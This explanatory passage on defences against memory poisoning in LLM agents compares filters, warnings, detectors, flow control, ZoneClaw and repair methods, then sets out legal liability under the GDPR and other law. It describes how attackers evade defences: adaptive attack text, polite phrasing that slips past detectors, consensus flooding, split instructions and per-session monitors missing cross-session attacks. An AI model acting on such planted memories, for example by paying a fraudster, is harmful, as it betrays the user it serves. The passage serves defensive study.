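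The software can also ask the user before it saves a memory. The wording matters, since Rehberger got Gemini to treat an ordinary reply as permission. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called PerMIT, which asks the user to confirm the exact value and limits the approval to a particular tool. The traveller can check a new email address with the agency if the prompt displays it, but not if the prompt only asks "Update your travel contacts?" When the agent reads mail overnight, confirmation doesn't help unless the entry waits for her approval. Nobody appears to have measured how often people approve a false entry when the prompts come many times a day.

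Other designs have a model judge each entry before the software saves it. *MemSentry* (2026) sorts proposed changes into those to accept, those to review and those to quarantine. Torres and colleagues built a filter called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

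U is the entry's value, based on its future usefulness u and its reliability r. V is its danger. The type score t ranges from 0 for a plain fact to 1 for an instruction, with contact details at 0.1. The origin score o ranges from 1 for the user to 0 for an unknown source, with an untrusted email at 0.2. The software saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An untrusted email that tells the agent to copy all messages to a stranger gets V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. The swindler's address counts as contact details, so its V is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates an agency's address as essential, U is at least 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the software saves the address. The formula therefore lets false facts through, and the middle level still admitted roughly 70 percent or more of the hostile entries with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

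At the strictest level, a model answers seven questions about each entry, such as whether it could change the agent's behavior or contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. This level admitted 15 percent of the hostile entries on average with three of the models, but 77 percent with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which could not handle the checklist. With a second screening at retrieval, the whole attack succeeded in under 12 percent of attempts on the three models and 20 percent on Llama. Scores on a simulated work week fell only slightly. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the filter.

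### Warning the model and scanning its input

Adding a warning to the system prompt takes almost no effort. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several warnings against their reusable attack text. One was a plain instruction not to form memories from outside content, and another was produced by an automatic search that kept rewriting the instruction until it resisted attacks. A third defence combined the plain warning with markers around each document that labelled it untrusted. The researchers then let the attacker see the defended prompt and refine the attack text against it. The table shows the percentage of false memories about behaviour that each model saved when it managed its own memory.

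| Model | No defense | Plain warning | Tuned warning | Tuned warning, adapted attack | Markers and warning | Markers and warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
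| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

The plain warning solved the problem on Gemini but had little effect on the GPT models. The tuned warning kept the write rate on Kimi to 6.2 percent, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent when the attacker adapted. Markers worked on Kimi but not on DeepSeek. A developer therefore has to test the warning on the model in use, against an attacker who has read it, and test again after changing the model.

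With either warning, the models still saved memories normally when users directly asked them to remember something. The test did not cover memories that an assistant saves on its own initiative, which a strict warning seems more likely to suppress.

Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with detection. A separate model, Gemma-4-26B, read each document before the assistant did and tried to find and remove the planted text. It scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the text. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a document. With as few as 125 training documents, a probe scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of poisoned and clean documents. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, and a probe trained on one model did no better than guessing on another until the researchers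 aligned the two models' activations.

Detectors catch fewer planted memories when the text lacks commands or other obvious patterns. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44 percent of the attacks that contained commands or other obvious patterns but only 42.50 percent of those that resembled ordinary facts and records. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help, while retraining another detector, PIGuard, raised its detection rate from 38.33 to 47.67 percent. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they ran PromptArmor on their own messages, where it flagged 85 percent of those phrased as orders and 6 percent of the polite ones.

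Even a 1 percent false alarm rate can be a problem in an inbox. If one email in a thousand is hostile, PromptArmor would flag about ten harmless emails for every hostile one that arrives, and it would miss a third of the hostile ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that the detector DataSentinel missed 91.59 percent of MemGhost's machine-written emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49.07 percent of cases.

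### Doubting what comes back

A defense at retrieval assumes that some bad entries are already in the store. One such defense, tested by Piet and colleagues, cuts each entry to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the length of typical successful attack emails, so that the condition ("when the user mentions tax") and the instruction that depends on it would probably end up in separate pieces. This was the weakest of their defenses. On Gemini, the attack still worked in 30 percent of cases with searchable conversations and 20 percent with Mem0. With a list of notes it worked in 85 percent, the same rate as without the defense, because an attacker can write a short instruction.

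Source labels let the agent repeat a claim without presenting it as fact. For example, the store can hold "an email of 3 March states that the agency has a new address" instead of "the agency's address is…". *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store that records what outsiders say as claims, and in 42 trials the agent never asserted one of these claims as fact. The trials covered only 14 different questions, and the design had no other protection.

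A trust score turns such labels into a number that decides whether the model receives the entry. The danger is in letting a model work out the score from the text. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a planted entry can earn high trust just by sounding confident. It proposes taking the lower of two scores:

trust(m) = min(trust in the source of m, trust in the content of m)

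Under this rule, a stranger's email cannot score above the limit for strangers' emails, however well it is written. The score also has to stay with the information when a trusted agent passes it on. Otherwise, the swindler's claim will be treated as trustworthy as soon as the traveller's own agent summarises it.

A-MemGuard, which Qianshan Wei and colleagues published in 2025, compares memories with each other. It retrieves several related entries and has the model reason from each one separately. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the software then scores how far each line of reasoning diverges from the rest and filters out entries whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It also stores the failure as a lesson, which the agent consults before similar decisions. If four of the traveller's memories led to the agency's old address and one to the swindler's, the swindler's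 would diverge from the rest. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the method stops more than 95 percent of attacks and slows the system by about 15 percent.

*MemForm* points out that the consensus check is undefined when the search returns a single record, which is often the case for a new user or contact. Torres and colleagues think the check does not suit memories that are plain facts, since a fact carries no line of reasoning. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent false entries until they become the consensus. MemoryDojo showed a milder form of this without flooding, when agents and memory systems copied a planted entry by themselves. A-MemGuard would also reject a true entry if the agency really had changed its address, because the new address would differ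 from the other entries.

### A week under information-flow control

The strongest guarantee comes from giving up on judging the text at all. Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and blocks certain actions once untrusted data is involved. Piet and colleagues used two labels, trusted and untrusted, and four rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model:

- A session starts as trusted. It becomes untrusted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted entry.
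- An untrusted session stays untrusted until it ends.
- Every entry the agent saves gets the label that the session has at that moment.
- In an untrusted session, the software blocks every attempt to send, reply to or forward an email.

Suppose that on Monday the traveller asks her agent to sort her mail. Opening the inbox makes the session untrusted, so when the agent reads the swindler's message and saves the new address, the software labels that entry "untrusted". On Tuesday she says that she prefers aisle seats. The agent has not opened the inbox in that session, so the entry is trusted. On Wednesday she asks the agent to email her sister about their seats. The memory search returns only Tuesday's entry, so the email goes out.

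On Thursday she asks the agent to email the agency to move her Lisbon flight. The search returns the swindler's address, which makes the session untrusted, so the software blocks the email. It does this however persuasive the entry is and whether or not the model treated it as true.

The attack succeeds only if the software sends an email in a session that has retrieved the planted entry. The agent saved that entry after reading the inbox, so the entry is untrusted. Retrieving it makes the session untrusted, and the software sends nothing from an untrusted session, so the attack cannot succeed. This proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The success rate was zero for every combination of model and memory design, but with 20 cases for each, a true rate of up to about 14 percent could also produce a zero.

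The rules give only a narrow guarantee, though. The agent may still put the swindler's address into a draft, and the traveller may copy the draft and send it herself. A false medical history would still affect the agent's advice, because the rules don't block the agent from talking to the user. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the ways the agent can send data out. Unit 42's travel chatbot leaked bookings through the tool it used to read web pages, so a developer would have to treat that tool both as a source of untrusted text and as a way to send data. An agent under the same rules could then read one web page but not open another.

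On Friday the traveller opens an invitation from her manager and tells the agent to reply "See you at four". The software blocks the reply too, although there has been no attack.

The problem also grows with honest use. If one entry in ten is untrusted and each search returns eight entries at random, the chance that all eight are trusted is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent, so more than half of all sessions would lose the ability to send. If the agent instead loads its full list of notes, a single untrusted entry would block sending in every session until somebody deleted or approved it. Users would then have to go back to confirming entries.

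### What the four defenses cost

Piet and colleagues measured how often the assistant completed each of seven kinds of task with no attack under way. The table gives the completion rates in percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable past conversations, the memory design that kept the most ability with the defenses in place.

| Task | No defense | User's words only | No saving after inbox | Short entries | Flow control |
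|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall the agent's own earlier answer | 95 | 25 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Recall something from a session that read email | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Recall something from long ago | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reply with details saved in a session that read email | 95 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
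| Reply with details from earlier, trusted sessions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Average of the seven | 99 | 89 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
| Attack success after 100 sessions | 85 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 0 |

Flow control and refusing to save after reading the inbox both average 71, but the traveller would notice different failures. Under flow control her assistant cannot answer her mail, while refusing to save leaves gaps in its memory. Piet and colleagues also report a harmonic mean, which drops to zero when any one task fails completely, and both defenses score zero on it.

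Flow control scored 100 on replies with details from trusted sessions, which is odd because the team predicted that it would block this task. As they define it, the task involves reading an email and answering it. The scoring may have accepted the right text even if the email was never sent. If the task fails in practice, the average drops to about 56.

No public data show how people use email assistants with memory, so the team invented three user profiles and weighted the tasks for each. The best balance for someone who mostly wants the assistant to remember things was to stop saving memories after the assistant reads the inbox. For someone who mostly handles email, it was to save only the user's words. A company could repeat the calculation with its own mix of tasks.

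### Keeping a claim without acting on it

Flow control blocks honest replies as well as dishonest ones because nothing ever loses its untrusted label. In *ZoneClaw* (October 2026), Ma, Lin and colleagues give memory entries a way to gain authority. To measure how much authority an entry has by default, they first put a harmless writing habit, adding a short review of risks to documents, into an OpenClaw agent's memory files. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, although nobody had asked for it. A user instruction against the habit cut this to zero, but a user can only write that instruction after noticing the problem.

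ZoneClaw splits the memory files into three zones. One holds the user's rules, which the agent cannot change. A trusted zone holds facts that the user has admitted or that the software has checked against approved sources. Everything from outside goes into an untrusted zone, together with its source. Four separate processes, all run by a language model, share the work:

- The Planner breaks the user's request into steps, using only the rules and the trusted zone.
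- The Observer reads email and web pages and writes what they claim into the untrusted zone. It cannot act on anything.
- The Gatekeeper compares those claims with the rules and the trusted zone, and only it can promote one.
- The Executor carries out the steps without seeing the untrusted zone.

The swindler's address would go into the untrusted zone and stay there, because nothing the traveller has already accepted supports it. If she then asked the agent to write to the agency, the Executor would find only the old address.

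Ma and colleagues tested four attacks. Two added a hidden step, such as copying emails to the attacker, and two sent the agent to a false source of information. The table shows the combined results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 120 trials and compares ZoneClaw with four defenses that the researchers adapted to OpenClaw's memory.

| Defense | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed correctly |
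|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97 | 71 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the agent saves | 82 | 67 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions as they happen | 72 | 66 |
| MELON | Re-runs steps with the user's request masked | 97 | 67 |
| PrivSep | Separates reading from acting | 60 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | Zones with a Gatekeeper | 0 | 114 |

Across four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defense. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in 6, and the agent completed its task in 458. All six successes were on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, with none on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The false claims were in the untrusted zone almost every time, so the agent was still saving new information. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper promoted harmless facts in all 30 trials and the attacker's instruction in none of 30.

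Removing the Gatekeeper and copying every claim into the trusted zone let the hidden-step attacks succeed in 15 of 30 trials. When the Gatekeeper stayed but could not compare claims with trusted content, only 2 of 30 attacks succeeded. It still promoted 21 of the false claims, and the remaining protection came from the model happening not to act on them.

ZoneClaw doesn't provide the kind of proof that flow control does. Its Gatekeeper is a language model that reads hostile text, and separate prompts and tool permissions isolate its processes less strongly than an operating system would. The team also tested two attackers who knew the design. One planted fake approvals and the other split the instruction into harmless-looking parts, and neither succeeded in 15 attempts. But both used the same email scenario on one model, and the team that devised the attacks had also built the defense. ZoneClaw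 processed fewer tokens and cost less to run than the four rivals, though passing work between the processes made it slower.

### Finding an entry that is already there

A monitor that examines one session at a time is unlikely to catch a planted memory. If an agent saves an address from an email in March, then looks it up and writes to it in June, each action looks normal on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses* points out that no single session contains evidence of both steps. Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDoG, which audits everything the agent did in a session against the user's request. It missed 93.46 percent of the MemGhost attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38 percent on the agent built with the Claude Code SDK.

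A search across sessions can draw on more evidence. If each memory entry has a number, a source and a date, and each action is logged with the numbers of the entries in the model's input, an operator can search for every email sent to an address that came from an outsider's message. This search would find the traveller's case without any judgement about whether the message looked malicious. It would also list every genuine contact she has gained by email, so somebody still has to review the results.

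Users have less to look at, because memory pages can be incomplete and logs such as Microsoft's are for a company's security staff. A memory page usually shows an entry's text, and a good false memory reads like an ordinary one. The traveller would have to remember the agency's real address to spot the wrong one. Showing the entry's source, its date and when the agent last used it would give her a reason to be suspicious.

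Asking the agent to report its actions also helps, though Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the model. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that saved the memory, stayed hidden and later worked fell from 75.0 to 1.8 percent. With Sonnet 4.6, it fell only from 48.2 to 23.2 percent. The agent on OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, so the report helps only if the user reads it and deletes the entry. A background run has no user to request a report, but a scheduler could include the request in the run's instructions and save the reports.

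### Removing it, and whatever grew from it

Deleting a planted memory works well when it is the only one planted. In their MemPoison experiments, Wang and colleagues deleted only the record they had planted and reran the search. The agent's behaviour returned to normal in more than 90 percent of the cases that had gone wrong.

By June, however, the traveller's store may hold more than one entry with the false address. The software may have condensed March into a summary of her travel contacts, and the agent may have recorded that it wrote to the agency successfully. The swindler wrote neither entry. *MemLineage* (2026) explains why a filter cannot pick out such a summary. A model wrote it from what was in its input, and without a record of that input it looks like any other summary. MemLineage therefore gives each entry a signed trust label and links to the entries it came from. An operator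 can then follow the links from the bad email to everything derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system from Zep that similarly links each part of a saved skill to the runs that support it. If somebody deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skills that relied on it until they have been repaired.

A snapshot, a dated copy of the whole store, allows a return to a clean state without tracing anything. If t is the last moment before the agent read the email, the operator restores the store as it was at t, M_t, and then adds back whatever is safe:

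M_clean = M_t ∪ {m saved after t : m does not derive from the email}

The second part needs the same provenance records. Without them, the operator must either lose three months of legitimate memories or restore the summary. The snapshots must also go back to before the memory was planted. The Trojan Hippo entry still worked after 100 sessions, so if an operator keeps copies for only 30 days, every copy might contain such an entry. Keeping copies for longer is hard to reconcile with a user's request to have her data erased.

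Two groups have measured how well repair works. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test that planted 30 entries in a store, some direct, some reworded or mixed with other material, some dormant and some in the form of procedures. It then scored seven ways of cleaning up:

RC = H(E, K) × B

E is the share of planted entries removed, and K measures how much useful memory remains. H is the harmonic mean of E and K, and B measures whether the planted material stays out. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A clean-up that permanently removed every planted entry but kept only half of the useful memory would score 0.67. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, removing four of the five kinds of entry but not the mixed ones. OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036, because they look for attack patterns and leaked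 secrets, and a plausible false fact contains neither. The winning method uses a source field supplied by the format under test, so the format's developers had an interest in the result.

*MemSecBench* (2026) is larger, with 310 cases on 24 combinations of model, agent software and memory system. Where poisoning had succeeded, the repaired store passed the check for removal in 86.3 percent of cases, but passed the check that harmless memories had survived in only 62.5 percent, so repairs failed more often by damaging good memories than by leaving bad ones behind. The traveller's agent, for example, could forget both the swindler and her medical need for an aisle seat.

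There is much less evidence on repair than on attacks. All three tests began with entries that researchers had planted, so nobody first had to suspect that something was wrong. There seems to be no published account of an operator cleaning a real customer's memory after a real attack, and no test on a store that one person had built up over a year. Repair also changes only the store, so it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent to the swindler, or any booking reference in it.

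## Who is legally responsible, and what happens to trust?

When a leak or payment can't be reversed, the law decides who bears the loss. As of early December 2026, no court in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have ruled on harm caused by an agent's persistent memory. Regulators have explained how they expect existing law to apply to agents, and courts have decided related cases about a chatbot, misdirected letters and deleted chats. Two invented examples show how far those rules reach. In one, a customer's invoice appears in another customer's chat. In the other, a planted memory leads an agent to pay a fraudster.

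A company is unlikely to escape legal responsibility by blaming its AI agent. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that agents are not legal entities, "even if organisations using agentic AI may seek to blame it for errors". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, takes the same view, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The organisation that deploys the agent and decides its purpose stays responsible even when the agent carries out the work.

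### An invoice in the wrong chat

Suppose an accounting company runs an assistant that answers questions about its customers' books. The company stores the assistant's memory with a specialist provider and buys the model from an AI lab. A plumber asks for his recent invoices and, although no one has attacked the system, the list includes one that a bakery sent to a café.

The main law in the EU and the UK is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though the UK has its own version. It protects living people, not companies. If the only personal data in an invoice between two limited companies is a contact's name and email address, the GDPR still applies. It does not cover the bakery's prices and customer list, so the bakery would have to rely on its contract and the law of confidence to protect them.

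The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bakery chose to invoice the café, so it is normally the controller. The accounting company is its processor, and the memory provider is a further processor below that. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) suggests asking what role a human supplier would have had. An agent service that books staff travel, for example, has the same role as an outside travel agency.

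As a result, the bakery may have to report a leak that its supplier caused. A processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, a controller counts as aware once its processor has informed it. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. If an honest plumber reports and deletes one leaked invoice, the bakery may not have to notify the regulator, but it must still keep a record of the breach.

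The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal was still waiting for a committee decision in the summer, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, and the law firm Noerr reported no decisive progress among the member states in June. The 72-hour deadline therefore still applies.

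With an agent, it may be hard to tell when the 72-hour period for reporting a breach begins. Under the EDPB's guidelines, it starts when the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. If the model may have made up what it showed, as with Muse's bank balances, the company first has to find out whether the data was real. In an October call for evidence on agents, the ICO recommended logging so that organisations can reconstruct what happened, according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

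### Who pays for the leak

Both controllers and processors must take security measures that suit the risk, and controllers must also build data protection into the design of their systems. In 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove that security was poor, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. Records of tests with marker entries would help the controller do so. Instructing the model to protect private data would help much less, because such instructions often fail in experiments.

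The AEPD's guidance is more specific about memory, advising organisations to consider separate memories for each purpose, case and user, and to ask whether they need to keep past customers' data at all. If an agent draws on other customers' data every time it runs, the organisation needs a legal basis for that too. The guidance does not bind courts, but a Spanish regulator investigating a leak would presumably start from it.

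People named on the invoice can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if they suffered damage, which may be distress and need not be serious. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), hundreds of police officers sued after their pension statements went to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal in London held that they did not have to prove that anybody had opened the letters, but any fear of misuse had to be well founded. The café owner's case could be stronger on disclosure because the plumber saw the invoice, but she might struggle to show that she has good reason to fear misuse.

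A processor owes compensation only if it broke a duty that applies to processors or went beyond its instructions. A memory provider whose own code ignored the access labels, as MemClaw's did in one test, could be liable. One that correctly ran a badly written query would have a better defence. When several parties bear some responsibility, each owes the claimant the full amount and can recover the others' shares afterwards. Regulators can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles.

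The AI lab faces the least legal risk, because its model only repeated what the software had given it. The lab would be exposed to liability if its own servers had mixed up the customers, as ChatGPT's cache did in 2023, or if it had kept the invoice for its own purposes.

A supplier may also count as a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. The ICO has seen developers accept responsibility only for building and securing an agent. According to The Legal 500, it replied that a company that sets an agent's permissions and access controls may be helping to decide how the data is used, which is what a controller does. If the accounting company saves lessons from the bakery's account to improve the assistant for everybody, it is using the data for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

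If the plumber had extracted the invoice on purpose, as in the MEXTRA attack, he could face prosecution. UK law makes it an offence to knowingly obtain or keep personal data without the controller's consent, and to gain unauthorised access to a computer. It is less certain that the second offence would apply, because he used his own account and asked questions that the assistant answered. American courts face a similar difficulty. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the federal hacking law as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Courts do not appear to have tested whether a chatbot that answers every question has any closed parts.

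The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a breach notification law, but most cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number, or an account number with its password. An ordinary invoice contains neither, so a leak that a European company must report within three days may require no notice in much of the US.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company promises to keep each customer's agent memory separate and then mixes them, the FTC can enforce that promise whether or not the data is on a state's list of protected data.

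### Patients and clients

Health data has stricter rules in the US. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a medical practice must have a contract with any supplier that handles patient information on its behalf, including the supplier of an agent's memory. If an assistant reveals one patient's diabetes treatment to another patient, the law presumes a breach unless the practice can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The practice must tell the affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. The rules are more lenient when the information accidentally reaches a colleague, as long as both people may handle patient records and nobody misuses it. HIPAA generally does not apply when someone tells a personal assistant about her own illness.

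For lawyers, the closest US guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. It warns that "self-learning" tools, which use what lawyers type to improve later answers, can reveal one client's information to a lawyer working on another matter, even if only one firm uses the tool. Lawyers therefore need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Persistent memory creates the same risk more directly than training does, because it can retrieve exactly what a lawyer entered.

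The opinion is advisory, and state bars and courts decide whether to follow it. It would not bind an English lawyer like the one whose agent drafted a letter for the builder's opponent that proposed the builder's £40,000. But English professional rules also protect former clients' secrets, and she had promised the builder confidentiality. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the House of Lords held that a firm holding a former client's secrets must show there is no real risk that they will reach people who act for an opponent. KPMG had separated its teams, but that was not enough. A firm whose teams share an agent would presumably have to show that the agent's memory is separated too.

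### A payment to a fraudster

Suppose the traveller's personal assistant has saved the swindler's address as her travel agency's. In June she asks it to pay the £1,800 she owes for the Lisbon trip. The assistant writes to the saved address for payment details, receives the swindler's account number and sends the money.

| Party | What she could rely on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company offering the assistant | Contract, negligence, data protection law | Showing what reasonable care required |
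| Memory provider | Data protection law, if its own security failed | She has no contract with it |
| Model maker | Possibly negligence | Separating the model's fault from the software's |
| Swindler | Fraud | Finding him and the money |
| Her bank | Refund rules | Whether she authorised the payment |

One company may fill the first three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If the traveller runs a free agent herself, the first row may have no company to sue.

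The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

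*Moffatt* gives the traveller some support, but it is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. It also involved an airline giving information about its own fares, through a chatbot nobody had tampered with. The assistant's maker would argue that it did not invent the false address and that a criminal caused the loss. A court would then have to decide whether the maker should have prevented a known kind of attack.

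A company would find it hard to call that kind of attack unforeseeable, because published research describes it. Human approval also looks like an ordinary precaution. The AEPD lists memory poisoning among the threats to agents and recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments. The ICO similarly expects approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. A company whose assistant pays a new account without asking would have trouble showing that it had been careful.

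If the assistant did ask and the traveller clicked "approve", the company would have a better defence, though much would depend on what the prompt showed her. She would have had a real chance to stop the payment if it showed a new account number and the email it came from, but not if it read only "Pay travel agency £1,800?" The AEPD warns organisations against putting all the responsibility on the person supervising the agent when the cause lies in the agent's design.

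Companies also try to assign responsibility through their terms. Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, according to The Straits Times. In the UK and the EU, a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, and UK law doesn't let a trader contract out of its duty to provide a service with reasonable care. In March, the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, issued guidance for businesses that use agents, according to TechRound (2026).

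Data protection law may give the traveller another claim. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data, so a stranger's false entry in her profile could count as a breach even if nothing leaked. She could claim the £1,800, because Article 82 covers financial loss. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice also held that a controller does not escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage. The company could answer that a travel agency's address is not information about her. That defence would be weaker if the false entry were a medical history or a preference.

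The model maker's share of the blame would be hard to establish. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, how often GPT-5.5 saved false memories depended heavily on the software around it. The model maker could cite that result and blame the software, while the company that wrote the software could point to models that resisted better under the same conditions.

The bank may be the traveller's quickest source of a refund, but payment rules are designed for payments made by either the customer or a thief. UK banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they must also reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. Here the traveller authorised a payment to her agency, and the swindler deceived software rather than her. In the US, a consumer who gives another person the means to make payments generally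 bears the loss if that person misuses them, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

The swindler has committed fraud in any of these countries. England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, so he could not argue that he deceived only a computer. By contrast, companies that hide a request for the AI agent to remember them behind a summary button take no money directly. EU and UK consumer law still prohibits misleading people by hiding commercial intent, and the FTC could treat the same conduct as deception. However, no regulator appears to have brought a case over planted recommendations.

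### New European rules on products and AI

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The maker of a component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a memory provider or model maker could be liable too. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability through its terms, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. People who release free, open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt.

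The directive would nevertheless not help the traveller recover her £1,800, because it covers only certain kinds of damage.

| What follows from the bad memory | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a fraudster | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A patient suffers injury after advice based on a false medical history | Yes |
| The agent deletes a user's family photographs | Yes |
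| The agent deletes a firm's accounts | No, the data was for professional use |
| A stranger sees private details | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

The timing may also cause disputes. An assistant released before the deadline stays under the old rules, but the directive's preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, including one caused by an AI system's continuous learning. Ordinary memory entries are probably too minor to count. A major rebuild of the memory system, like OpenAI's in June, might count if it came after the deadline. National courts will have to decide. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

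The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15 calls for measures against manipulated training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention memory, but a hostile email would seem to qualify as an input designed to make a model err, even if it takes effect weeks later. The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

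These duties do not apply yet. An amending law published in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them from August 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

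Even then, Article 15 would probably not apply to the accounting assistant or the traveller's assistant, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants and has stored a planted document's claim that one university's degrees are worthless. The postponement does not weaken data protection law either. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR in place, with narrow exceptions. EDPB (2026) promised joint guidelines with the Commission this year on how the two laws apply together.

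The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defects. The bill is still pending and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

### Deleting a fact that has spread

Suppose the traveller asks the travel company to erase its records of her knee operation. Under the GDPR she can generally demand this once the company no longer needs the information or she withdraws the consent it relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. It deletes the March entry, but a summary of her travel needs still mentions the knee, the logs still contain the original conversation, and a shared lesson describes a customer with a recent knee operation who got a free seat change to Lisbon.

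Her right applies to the information about her wherever it is recorded, so the company must also change the summary, as well as the logs unless it has a separate reason to keep them. It must also tell anyone it passed the information to, such as an airline, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The AEPD expects organisations to design memory and logs so that they can carry out such requests.

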